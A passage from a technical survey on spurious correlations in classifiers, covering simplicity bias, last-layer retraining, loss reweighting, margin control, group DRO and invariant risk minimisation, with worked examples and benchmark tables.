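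β_sp³·(2p - 1) > β_inv³,

where p is the majority's share of the training data. At p = 0.9 the spurious feature only needs to be 1.08 times as strong. The kernel analysis of Fazla and Hashemi gave a similar threshold of 1.12 for the four-point model, but there the two features grow at comparable speeds. In the convolutional network the winner takes nearly everything. At the end of the period that the theorem covers, the filters have hardly moved towards the invariant feature, and the network misclassifies the minority group. If the invariant feature is the stronger one, the network learns it first even when the groups are unbalanced.

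Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, measure how consistently a feature appears by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is its noise divided by its size. For a two-layer network trained with squared loss, they bound the invariant feature's contribution to the output early in training by about √2 times the spurious feature's ratio divided by the invariant feature's. If the spurious feature is ten times as consistent, the bound is 0.14, for labels of ±1. As in the XOR theorem, the minority share has to shrink as the problem grows. The analysis relies on the network being nearly linear early in training. A linear classifier can't learn XOR, so the analysis explains a preference among features that are all easy to represent.

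### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Strength and simplicity both make a feature more available. In the XOR model, x₃ is less predictive than XOR but much more available.

Hermann and colleagues use data that resemble the two-Gaussian model, with some added correlation between the features. They multiply each feature by an amplification factor and place it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Since the best classifier for such training data also uses the spurious feature, they subtract that classifier's reliance on it from the network's and call the difference *shortcut bias*. A positive bias means that the network relies on the spurious feature more than the log-odds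 warrant.

When two features were both 90% predictive, networks with ReLU neurons, the kind in the XOR model, relied more on the one that was amplified more. With 64-fold amplification, this bias persisted even when the spurious feature was only 85% predictive. Adding layers increased the bias. In images where the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was somewhat less predictive. On Waterbirds, the network also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Covering parts of the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

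Linear networks showed little bias because neither feature is fully predictive here. The loss therefore has a unique minimiser, and if a feature becomes 64 times larger, its weight can become 64 times smaller without changing any output. The earlier finding that linear classifiers rely more on a larger spurious feature applies to separable data, where the choice between classifiers depends on the norm of their weights and a larger feature needs less weight.

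Hermann and colleagues also prove, using a kernel approximation for wide two-layer networks, that linear networks have no availability bias and that ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The linear result is weaker than it sounds, because their test measures only how the direction of the learned function changes when the features are rescaled. The linear kernel allows only one direction in this setting, so the measured change is always zero, even though that direction already weights each feature by the square of its amplification. The ReLU result relies on a quadratic approximation of the kernel and on features with very little noise.

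### Is the invariant feature in the network at all?

A network that relies on the background may have failed to learn the animal's shape, or it may have learned the shape but given it too little weight. In the second case, retraining the last layer could be enough to fix the problem.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give the best-known evidence that networks do learn the invariant feature. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the bird matched its background, then tested them on normal pictures and on pictures of the same kind of birds against plain grey.

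| Agreement in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

On images without backgrounds, the networks recognised birds almost equally well, however strongly background and bird type had been correlated in training. But they had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have been able to represent birds before training on Waterbirds.

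The researchers therefore also trained ResNet-20 networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. To test what each network had represented, they trained a logistic regression on its last convolutional features, using data in which the halves were unrelated. When the halves had agreed on 95% or 99% of training images, the regression classified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When they had agreed on 100%, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. The regression still classified the bottom digits and the clothes well, but not the cars and trucks.

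*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied the same kind of test to networks trained to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. These networks outperformed ERM largely because their last layer weighted the features better, while their representation of the invariant feature improved little.

Retraining the last layer could not fix the network in the XOR theorem. When x₃ alone decides which neurons are active, each neuron's output is linear in x₁ and x₂ for any given x₃, and no weighted sum of linear functions classifies all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ correctly. So for nearly all inputs, the network has no usable version of the invariant feature. The closest experimental match is the cars and trucks at 100% agreement, where the invariant feature is complex and there are no minority examples. With a constant minority share and enough training,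 the networks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations instead develop a separate set of XOR neurons that a retrained last layer could use.

Noise can also keep the invariant feature out of the representation. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves that last-layer retraining works when the invariant feature is less noisy than the spurious one. When it is noisier, the error after retraining can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of the squared ratio of their noise levels. Benchmarks with clean images may therefore overstate how well last-layer retraining works.

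Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helps even on held-out data with unbalanced groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because ERM had collapsed the features of each class to a single point on the training data but not on held-out data. On four benchmarks, they found no such collapse within the usual training time. Retraining helped mainly when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and the benefit vanished when the balance was the same. They assumed, but did not test, that the network had learned both features, and their results show that new data alone does not correct the weighting of those features.

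The two features may also be less stably separated within a network than the XOR simulations suggest. Barsbey's study of large learning rates tracked the filters of ResNet-18 networks on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, filters that responded mainly to the digit tended to keep doing so, while filters that responded mainly to the colour often changed. In a smaller network, large gradient steps reset a neuron's growing use of colour. The XOR theorem requires a learning rate well below 1/log³ d, so it doesn't cover training with such large steps.

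## Changing the loss or the weight of examples

A classifier can come to rely on spurious features for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For example, giving both groups equal weight cancels the effect of their unequal sizes, but on separable data it does not change the max-margin classifier that gradient descent eventually approaches.

### Equal weight for both groups

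Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually one divided by the size of its group. In the four-point model, this replaces p with one half, so the classifier's weight on the spurious feature stays at zero throughout training.

Equal weights also help when the invariant feature is only partially predictive. In the earlier pool, where 90% of the data came from a = 2 and 10% from a = -2, equal weights restore the equal mixture, and ERM's target for that mixture is the invariant classifier.

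They are much less effective against a geometric skew. Take the earlier worked example, with hard majority points y·(1, 2) and easy minority points y·(6, -2), and let there be nine majority examples for each minority one. Gradient descent with very small steps on the exponential loss, starting from zero, gives these ratios of spurious to invariant weight:

| Time t | No weighting | Equal group weights |
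|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the spurious parts of the first step cancel exactly. But the minority points are easy, so their loss soon falls almost to zero, and multiplying it by a weight then has little effect. At about t = 1 the ratio passes 0.5, and from then on the classifier misclassifies a hard animal on the wrong background, y·(1, -2).

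Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why the limit is the same. A weight of 9 acts on the loss like nine copies of the example, and copies do not move the max-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the direction of a linear classifier converges to the max-margin direction for any fixed positive weights. The distance to that direction still shrinks like 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor. By their bound, convergence is fastest when the weights match each example's share in the max-margin solution. In the worked example, the majority's share is 93%, so equal weights slow convergence to an undesirable classifier. When no linear classifier can separate the data, the weights do change the final classifier.

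Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already seen the effect in neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and found that the example weights mattered early in training, but that for most ratios, after enough training, the result was indistinguishable from training without them. A penalty on the network's squared parameters restored part of the example weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

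*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that adjusting the weights during training does not help either, as long as each example's weight converges to a positive value. Its theorems for linear models assume linearly independent inputs, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. With squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to w, and only one such combination fits all the labels, so any weighting that reaches zero training error ends at the same classifier. With the logistic loss, the common limit is again the max-margin classifier.

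Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide networks. They could not do so for the unregularised logistic loss, because the weights grow without limit under that loss and the linear approximation of the network is no longer accurate.

### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping and strong regularisation work by preventing the classifier from fitting the training data completely. Zhai and colleagues prove that weaker regularisation is not enough for wide networks with squared loss. If a penalty on the distance from the starting weights still lets the training error fall below ε, the network's outputs are within order √ε of those of unregularised ERM. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, weighted and unweighted training reached the same weights. With a penalty of 10, they reached different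 weights, but the training loss no longer went to zero.

Changing the tail of the loss gets round the problem while still fitting every example. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/margin. An example with margin 10 then keeps 2.25 times the gradient of one with margin 15, rather than about 150 times, so examples with larger margins continue to count. The limiting direction is the unit vector w that minimises

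Σ weight_i / (y_i·(w·x_i))^α

among those that classify every training example correctly, where α is the power in the tail. For α = 1, the worked example with nine majority examples for each minority one now gives:

| Weight on each minority example | Limit of w_sp/w_inv | Margin on unseen y·(1, -2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1.17 | negative |
| 9 (equal group weights) | 0.64 | negative |
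| 81 | 0.20 | positive |
| 729 | -0.09 | positive |

Equal group weights help but correct too little, and a weight of 729 corrects slightly too much. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for classes of unequal size. In their high-dimensional model, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each example's contribution to w grows only like the cube root of its weight. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, balancing their contributions requires a weight of about τ³ on each example in the smaller class. Under their conditions, this weighting brings the test error close to zero, while the max-margin classifier's error stays at or above 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough.

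They also tested the polynomial loss on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the spurious feature. They used 2% of the training set, which left only 33 pictures in the smallest group. For networks trained well past 100% training accuracy, weighting the examples had little effect with the logistic loss. The weighted polynomial loss did significantly better, and squaring the weights improved it further. With early stopping, the two losses performed similarly.

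Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and require a larger margin from the minority. Their loss for an example in group g is

ω_g · log(1 + exp(ι_g) · exp(-Δ_g·y·f(x))).

For linear classifiers, the weight ω_g and the offset ι_g provably do not affect the limit, while the factor Δ_g does. In the limit, the constraint y·f(x) ≥ 1 becomes y·f(x) ≥ 1/Δ_g, so a smaller Δ_g for the minority gives it a larger margin. But the gradient at f = 0 is proportional to Δ_g, so a smaller Δ_g also gives the minority less influence early in training. The offset can compensate for that.

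In the worked example, requiring the minority examples to have six times the margin of the majority gives exactly the invariant classifier. But the right factor depends on how much easier the minority examples are, which is not known in advance. In the four-point model with B = 1, where both groups are equally hard, requiring three times the margin from the minority changes the weights from (1, 0) to (2, -1), so the classifier relies on the background in reverse.

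### Margin control

Puli and colleagues propose giving every example the same margin. A classifier that relies on the background has larger margins on the majority than on the minority, so equal margins should remove that reliance. They prove this for the four-point model with added noise coordinates, x = (B·z, y, δ). If there are fewer dimensions than examples, any linear classifier with the same margin b on all training examples must have weights (0, b, 0, ..., 0).

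The proof is a matter of counting equations. Equal margins mean that

w·(y_i·x_i) = b for i = 1, ..., n.

The second coordinate of y_i·x_i is always 1, so (0, b, 0, ..., 0) is a solution. With more equations than unknowns and random noise, there is no other. (The sample must contain both majority and minority examples. Otherwise the first two coordinates of y_i·x_i are proportional, and one can replace the other.)

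To approach equal margins by gradient descent, the loss must start rising again once a margin is large enough. One of their losses, the *damped* loss, is

log(1 + exp(-m·(1 - σ(m/T)))),

where m is the margin, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(-s)) and T is a constant. The damped quantity m·(1 - σ(m/T)) is largest at m = 1.278T, where it equals 0.278T. (The paper gives 0.278T as the optimal margin itself, but that is the value after damping.) Beyond that point a larger margin raises the loss. In the experiment described earlier, with 1,000 examples and 300 features, this loss led to near-perfect test accuracy, where ERM had stayed below 40%.

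*Spectral decoupling*, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021, has a similar effect. It adds a penalty on the size of the output:

log(1 + exp(-m)) + λ·f(x)².

In the four-point model, the two group margins can vary independently, so both take the value that minimizes this expression, about 1.18 for λ = 0.1. Because the margins are equal, the spurious weight is zero for every p. With a penalty on the weights instead, the ratio was still 0.19 at λ = 0.001. Plain squared error is smallest when every example has a margin of exactly 1, so under the theorem's conditions it also returns the invariant classifier.

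The theorem depends on having few dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins. Suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority examples, 10,000 noise coordinates and B = 10. The smallest-norm classifier with a margin of 1 everywhere gets about 0.70 of its output from the background and only 0.04 from the invariant feature. The noise coordinates make up the difference on the training examples, so the classifier fails on nearly all new minority examples.

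Margin control also depends on the invariant feature having the same strength in every example. In the worked example for geometric skew, equal margins require w_inv + 2·w_sp = 6·w_inv - 2·w_sp, which gives w_sp/w_inv = 1.25. The max-margin classifier already has this ratio, so margin control changes nothing. A network could do better if it learned to give the same output for hard and easy animals, which a linear function of x_inv can't do.

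Minimising any of the four losses that Puli and colleagues propose is the wrong aim if the invariant feature is only partially predictive. Each loss is still lower for a prediction of the right sign than for its opposite, so with unlimited data and a flexible model, the best output has the same sign as the log-odds. For the two-Gaussian model trained at a = 2, that output has the same 91.0% error as ERM's target when a reverses to -2. Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a classifier must memorise them to have equal positive margins on all examples.

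The results on real data were better than these examples might suggest. The table shows the worst-group accuracy (%) of networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The first number in each cell is for models tuned with group labels in the validation set, and the second is for those tuned without them. *Just Train Twice* is a competing method that trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes.

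| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, as Puli and colleagues point out, so a gain of nearly ten points there suggests that the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions. But each number averages only two runs, and for ERM on CelebA the two differed widely. ERM's result on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, much as margin control does.

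### Optimising for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) changes the objective from the average loss to the largest group loss:

minimise over f: max over g of the average training loss in group g.

Sagawa and colleagues do this with weights that change during training. After each step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(ν · group loss), with constant ν > 0, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The method requires group labels for all training examples but not for test examples.

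The objective differs from equal weighting because it responds to how badly the classifier does on a group, whatever the group's size. On data that the classifier can fit completely, however, every group's loss can approach zero, so the largest one does too and the objective no longer favours the invariant classifier. The worst-group test accuracies from 2019 show how much regularisation matters:

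| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same regularisation that made group DRO work made ERM worse. A network that cannot fit every example has to make errors, and under ERM, errors in a small group add little to the loss. With early stopping on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 7.1% of its worst group's *training* images correctly, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Group DRO's average test accuracy was only slightly lower than ERM's, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.8 on CelebA.

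Regularisation leaves a larger gap between training and test accuracy in some groups than in others. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to tune, so that training concentrates more on small groups.

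### Discarding majority examples

*Subsampling* keeps only as many examples from each group as the smallest group has, then trains by ERM. Like reweighting, it needs group labels for the training set, but it can change the max-margin classifier because it removes points.

It also addresses one source of geometric skew. In the earlier example, where animals vary in strength between 1 and 11, the large majority group contained harder examples than the small minority group. With four examples in each group, the hardest has a strength of 3 on average in both, and the max-margin classifier for those averages puts no weight on the background. In any single sample, the groups can still differ by chance.

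Subsampling discards most of the training data. The smallest of Waterbirds' four groups has 56 training images, so a balanced set keeps only 224 of the original 4,795. For CelebA, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770. Losing this much data can greatly reduce accuracy if the features include a lot of noise. In the earlier problem, with 5 minority examples among 1,000 and 298 noise coordinates, subsampling leaves ten examples, and the max-margin classifier mostly memorises their noise. It no longer favours the majority, but it classifies only about 57% of new examples correctly in either group.

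Subsampling can work well in practice. Wang and colleagues found it a strong baseline even on their 2% sample of CelebA, presumably because their network had been pretrained on ImageNet and did not have to learn its features from so few images.

Deng and colleagues' method, PDE, first trains on a balanced subset and then gradually adds the remaining data. In their convolutional model, a balanced training set makes the gradient on the spurious feature zero at the start of training. The optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, is meant to keep the network learning the invariant feature as the imbalance returns. PDE needs group labels for training and for choosing the final model.

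### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues used last-layer retraining to show that networks often do learn the invariant feature, but the method is also a remedy. One trains a network by ERM, freezes all but the last layer, and refits that layer by logistic regression on held-out data with groups of equal size. The objective is the ordinary logistic loss, and only the held-out examples need group labels.

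This corrects the weight that the last layer gives to each feature, but it can't recover a feature that the network has not represented.

### How the methods compare

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) both compare methods, taking most of their figures for older methods from earlier papers. Park and colleagues also introduce a new method, SCER, which adds two terms to the worst-group loss. One discourages the last layer from using the average difference between backgrounds within a class, and the other encourages it to use the average difference between classes on the same background.

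| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Printed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 69.1% | 62.6% | Park and colleagues |
| Resampling to equal groups | training | 77.7% | 87.4% | Park and colleagues |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 78.6% | 89.0% | Park and colleagues |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | Garg and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | Garg and colleagues |
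| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | Garg and colleagues |
| PDE | training and validation | 90.3% | 91.0% | Park and colleagues |
| SCER | training | 91.2% | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |

All these methods beat ERM on both datasets, but their ranking is much less certain. Group DRO's result on Waterbirds differs by 12 points between the two papers, and Just Train Twice scores 15 points higher here than in Puli and colleagues' experiments. Because the same method varies this much between setups, differences of one or two points between the leading methods mean little.

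A method that does well on these two datasets can still do worse than ERM on another. On MetaShift, another image benchmark in Park and colleagues' comparison, PDE's worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 82.6% for ERM, 85.6% for group DRO and 86.7% for SCER. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Both are pretrained but small and old by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

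Methods that need no group labels in training usually have to guess the groups, often from a first model's mistakes. Garg and colleagues calculate how well this works when the first model predicts the spurious feature with a fixed probability. If that probability is 98% and minority examples make up 5% of the data, 72% of the model's mistakes are minority examples. But the calculation assumes that the first model follows the spurious feature almost exclusively, and the networks in Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiments did not.

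### Worst-group accuracy and the worst case

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, which equals the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups. A classifier that minimised this objective on the true distribution would therefore be minimax-optimal for those mixtures and that loss. High worst-group accuracy on a benchmark is weaker evidence of optimality, because it doesn't rule out a better classifier.

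It also covers only labelled groups. If the camera used for Waterbirds pictures also correlated with the kind of bird, a classifier could do well in all four groups of bird and background and still fail when the cameras changed. Changes within a group, such as a stronger background, cause the same problem.

If the environments are less varied than the mixtures, worst-group accuracy can favour the classifier with the higher worst-case error. For example, the two groups in the two-Gaussian model might have a = 1 and a = -1, with the first group's share always between 70% and 95%. The invariant classifier then has a worst-group accuracy of 84.1% and an error of 15.9% in every environment. The classifier with weights u = 0.98 and v = 0.2 has a worst-group accuracy of 78.2%, but its error is at most 14.9% in any environment that can occur.

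## Finding the invariant features from several training environments

Most remedies in the previous section need someone to label the spurious feature on at least some examples. Data from several environments offer another way to identify it. An algorithm that is given each picture's environment can detect that the background's relation to the label changes between environments, which shows that the background is spurious. This method can miss spurious features, because a relation that holds in every training environment may still change at test time. Finding the invariant classifier is also useful only if the test environments vary enough for that classifier to have the lowest worst-case risk.

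This line of work began with invariant causal prediction, the search over feature sets mentioned earlier, which Peters and colleagues published in 2016. To test a set, the method fits a regression and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It doesn't suit images, because no single pixel is invariant or spurious. The number of sets doubles with each added variable, reaching 33 million at 25 variables. In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that invariant causal prediction and a later method of the same kind took more than half an hour with 25 variables.

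### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over sets with training. They split the classifier into a representation Φ(x), which may be a neural network, and a final function w applied to it. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) then solves

minimise Σ R_e(w(Φ(x))), summed over the training environments e,

subject to: in every training environment, no other function of Φ(x) has a lower risk than w.

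Under the logistic loss, the best function of Φ(x) is the log-odds of the label given Φ(x). The constraint therefore requires that, for each value of Φ(x), these log-odds be the same in every training environment where that value occurs.

For example, suppose the two-Gaussian model has training environments a = 1 and a = 2, and let Φ(x) = u·x_inv + v·x_sp with u² + v² = 1. Given the label, Φ(x) is normal with mean y·(u + av) and variance 1, so the log-odds are 2(u + av)·Φ(x). The constraint requires the multiplier 2(u + av) to be the same in both environments.

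| Weights (u, v) | Multiplier at a = 1 | Multiplier at a = 2 | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (0.98, 0.2) | 2.36 | 2.76 | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 4.24 | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Of the rows, only v = 0 satisfies the constraint, although every other row is at least as accurate in both environments. Keeping the two features separate doesn't satisfy it either, because the log-odds 2·x_inv + 2a·x_sp depend on a. A constant representation also satisfies it, but its logistic loss is 0.69, compared with 0.36 for the invariant classifier. IRM therefore returns 2·x_inv.

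Group DRO applied to the same two environments would return equal weights, because it minimises the loss at a = 1, the harder of the two. It protects against environments between those in the training data. Because a differs between the two training environments, IRM protects against the possibility that a could also be -2, but this lowers its accuracy in both.

The constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own for each environment, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, in which f is the whole classifier and w is just a number that multiplies its output:

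minimise Σ [ R_e(f) + λ·(d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ].

The penalty is zero if no small change in the scale of f would lower the risk in any environment. In the two-Gaussian model, this condition is enough to exclude the spurious feature from a linear classifier. If the weight vector has length s, the best rescaling factor in environment a is 2(u + av)/s, which can equal 1 in both environments only if v = 0. With a large λ, the practical version therefore also leads to 2·x_inv.

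### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough because there was only one spurious feature. Now suppose there are two, x_2 and x_3, each with variance 1. In one environment their means are y and 2y, and in the other they are 2y and y. The sum x_2 + x_3 then has mean 3y and variance 2 in both, so it looks invariant. It also predicts the label with an error of only 1.7%. IRM would return

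2·x_inv + 3·(x_2 + x_3),

which has an error of about 1% in training and 93% if both spurious features reverse.

A third environment in which both means are y would expose the problem, because the mean of the sum would fall from 3y to 2y. It would not help if both means were 1.5y, because the mean of the sum would still be 3y.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for how many training environments IRM needs in the many-dimensional version of this model. Let d_e be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of training environments, with unlimited data from each. If the input is a linear mixture of the features and Φ is linear, IRM finds the invariant classifier when E > d_e. When E ≤ d_e, its solution relies on spurious features, and some classifier that uses only spurious features even has a lower training risk than the invariant one. Photographs may have thousands of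 spurious dimensions, and few datasets have that many environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for linear regression that requires at least d - r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of the representation. In their simulations with 10 invariant and 10 spurious features, the bound is 12 environments even at r = 10, yet IRM trained on three was usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM at recovering the true weights. They suggest that in some problems only the invariant features can give matching predictions in two different environments.

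Nonlinear representations cause a different problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on inputs from the training environments, so its penalty is close to zero. But it behaves like ERM's classifier on nearly all inputs from an environment whose mean is far enough from the training means. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to 0. This is possible because typical inputs from different environments barely overlap in high dimensions, so a flexible representation can treat each region separately. The construction proves that the objective does not rule out such a classifier, but not that gradient descent would find it.

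### The gap between the ideal and the practical objective

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would help, while the original constraint allows any function of the representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difference can matter even with two binary features and unlimited data. It uses a simplified Coloured MNIST in which the digit x_1 and the colour x_2 are each +1 or -1. The digit differs from the label with probability α in every environment, and the colour differs from it with probability β, which varies between environments.

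With α = 0.1, training environments β = 0.2 and 0.25, and half the squared error as the loss, the three objectives lead to these classifiers:

| Objective | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss in the two training environments | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with rescaling only | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

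The practical constraint makes the classifier rely on colour *more* than ERM does. The classifier's output is too large when digit and colour agree and too small when they disagree. An unrestricted function of the output could correct both errors, but a single rescaling factor can't, because the gain from correcting one would be cancelled by the loss from worsening the other. This harms the classifier's confidence but doesn't change its predicted labels, which are the same for all three classifiers because each gives the digit more weight than the colour.

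More environments of this kind would not help. For a fixed α, the practical constraint is linear in β, so a classifier that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. By symmetry, the classifier is determined by its output p when both features are +1 and its output q when only the digit feature is +1. Subtracting the constraints for two values of β leaves either p = q, the invariant case, or p + q = 1/(1 - 2α). The second equation gives the unwanted solutions, and it is compatible with the constraint only if α is at most about 14.6%. The original Coloured MNIST, the field's standard demonstration, has α = 25%, which is above this limit. Kamath and colleagues confirm that the practical version finds the invariant classifier there.

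They also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, since a classifier that is invariant on the true distributions is usually not exactly invariant on finite samples from them. With large models, the benefit of such methods also fades once the classifier can fit every training example, as Wald and colleagues described.

### When the invariant feature determines the label

When the invariant features fully predict the label, IRM has little basis for ruling out classifiers that also use spurious features. In the four-point model, every classifier with w_inv > B·|w_sp| makes no errors in any environment. No function of its output can do better, so the IRM constraint holds when the loss is the error rate. Using IRMv1 with the logistic loss does not solve this problem. At B = 1 and p = 0.9, the weights (20, 10) rely partly on the background, but their penalty is only about 0.000000002 before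 multiplication by λ.

Ahuja and colleagues prove when this matters. In their model, a linear rule on the invariant features determines the label, apart from random label flips at a fixed rate. The training data leave a gap on either side of the true boundary. The outcome depends on the *support* of the features, the set of values they can take.

| Invariant features at test time | Spurious features at test time | Result |
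|---|---|---|
| Outside the training support | Anything | No deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest worst-case error |
| Within it | Only combinations with the invariant features that occur in training | Both ERM and IRM succeed |
| Within it | Outside the training support | Both ERM and IRM fail |

The impossibility result holds because several boundaries consistent with the training data fit through the gap, and a test environment can consist of inputs on which they disagree. When test inputs stay within the training support, a classifier can use the background and still be optimal, as in the four-point model. "Fail" here means that the objective does not single out the invariant classifier. Gradient descent still approaches that classifier in the four-point model, though very slowly.

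The proposed remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which favours the classifier whose output carries the least information among those that predict equally well. In the four-point model with p = 0.9, a representation that keeps only the invariant feature has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that keeps both features has 1.47 bits. Entropy is hard to optimise, so Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output instead:

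minimise Σ [ R_e(f) + λ·(IRMv1 penalty) + γ·Var(f) ].

When the outputs average zero, as they do for linear classifiers in the four-point model, their variance is the average of f(x)². Spectral decoupling uses this average as its penalty, and in the four-point model it removes the spurious weight without environment labels.

When invariant features only partially predict the label, compression can favour a spurious feature over them. Suppose the label is the XOR of two invariant coordinates with some noise, and a single spurious coordinate agrees with the noisy label more often than the XOR does. Keeping the spurious coordinate takes 1 bit and keeping the invariant ones takes 2, so the bottleneck favours the spurious one. The invariance constraint rules it out. Ahuja and colleagues prove that adding the bottleneck to IRM works in both a classification setting with fully informative invariant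 features and a linear regression setting with partially informative ones. The classification result does not require the spurious features to stay within their training support.

Their experiments on two of the linear unit tests were less tidy. The numbers are test errors, and guessing gives about 50%:

| Problem | Training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM + bottleneck | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
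| Cows and camels, fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

As the theory predicts, the bottleneck solved the cows and camels problem and IRM did not. But with six environments, combining the two did almost as badly on that problem as IRM alone. Someone who doesn't know which kind of problem they have therefore can't rely on the combined method to work on both, at least with the tuning used here.

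### How different the environments are

Two environments with a = 1 and a = 1.1 satisfy the same theorem as two with a = 1 and a = 2, but a finite sample may not reveal the smaller difference. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the size of the difference with a number γ, unrelated to the bottleneck's γ. For each value of the invariant features, they average each spurious feature within every environment and find the largest gap between these averages across environments. γ is the root mean square of this gap. If x_sp equals a·y plus noise, γ is proportional to the largest difference in a.

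Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant. For linear regression with Gaussian data and |E| environments, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C·k·(d - k) / (|E|·γ²),

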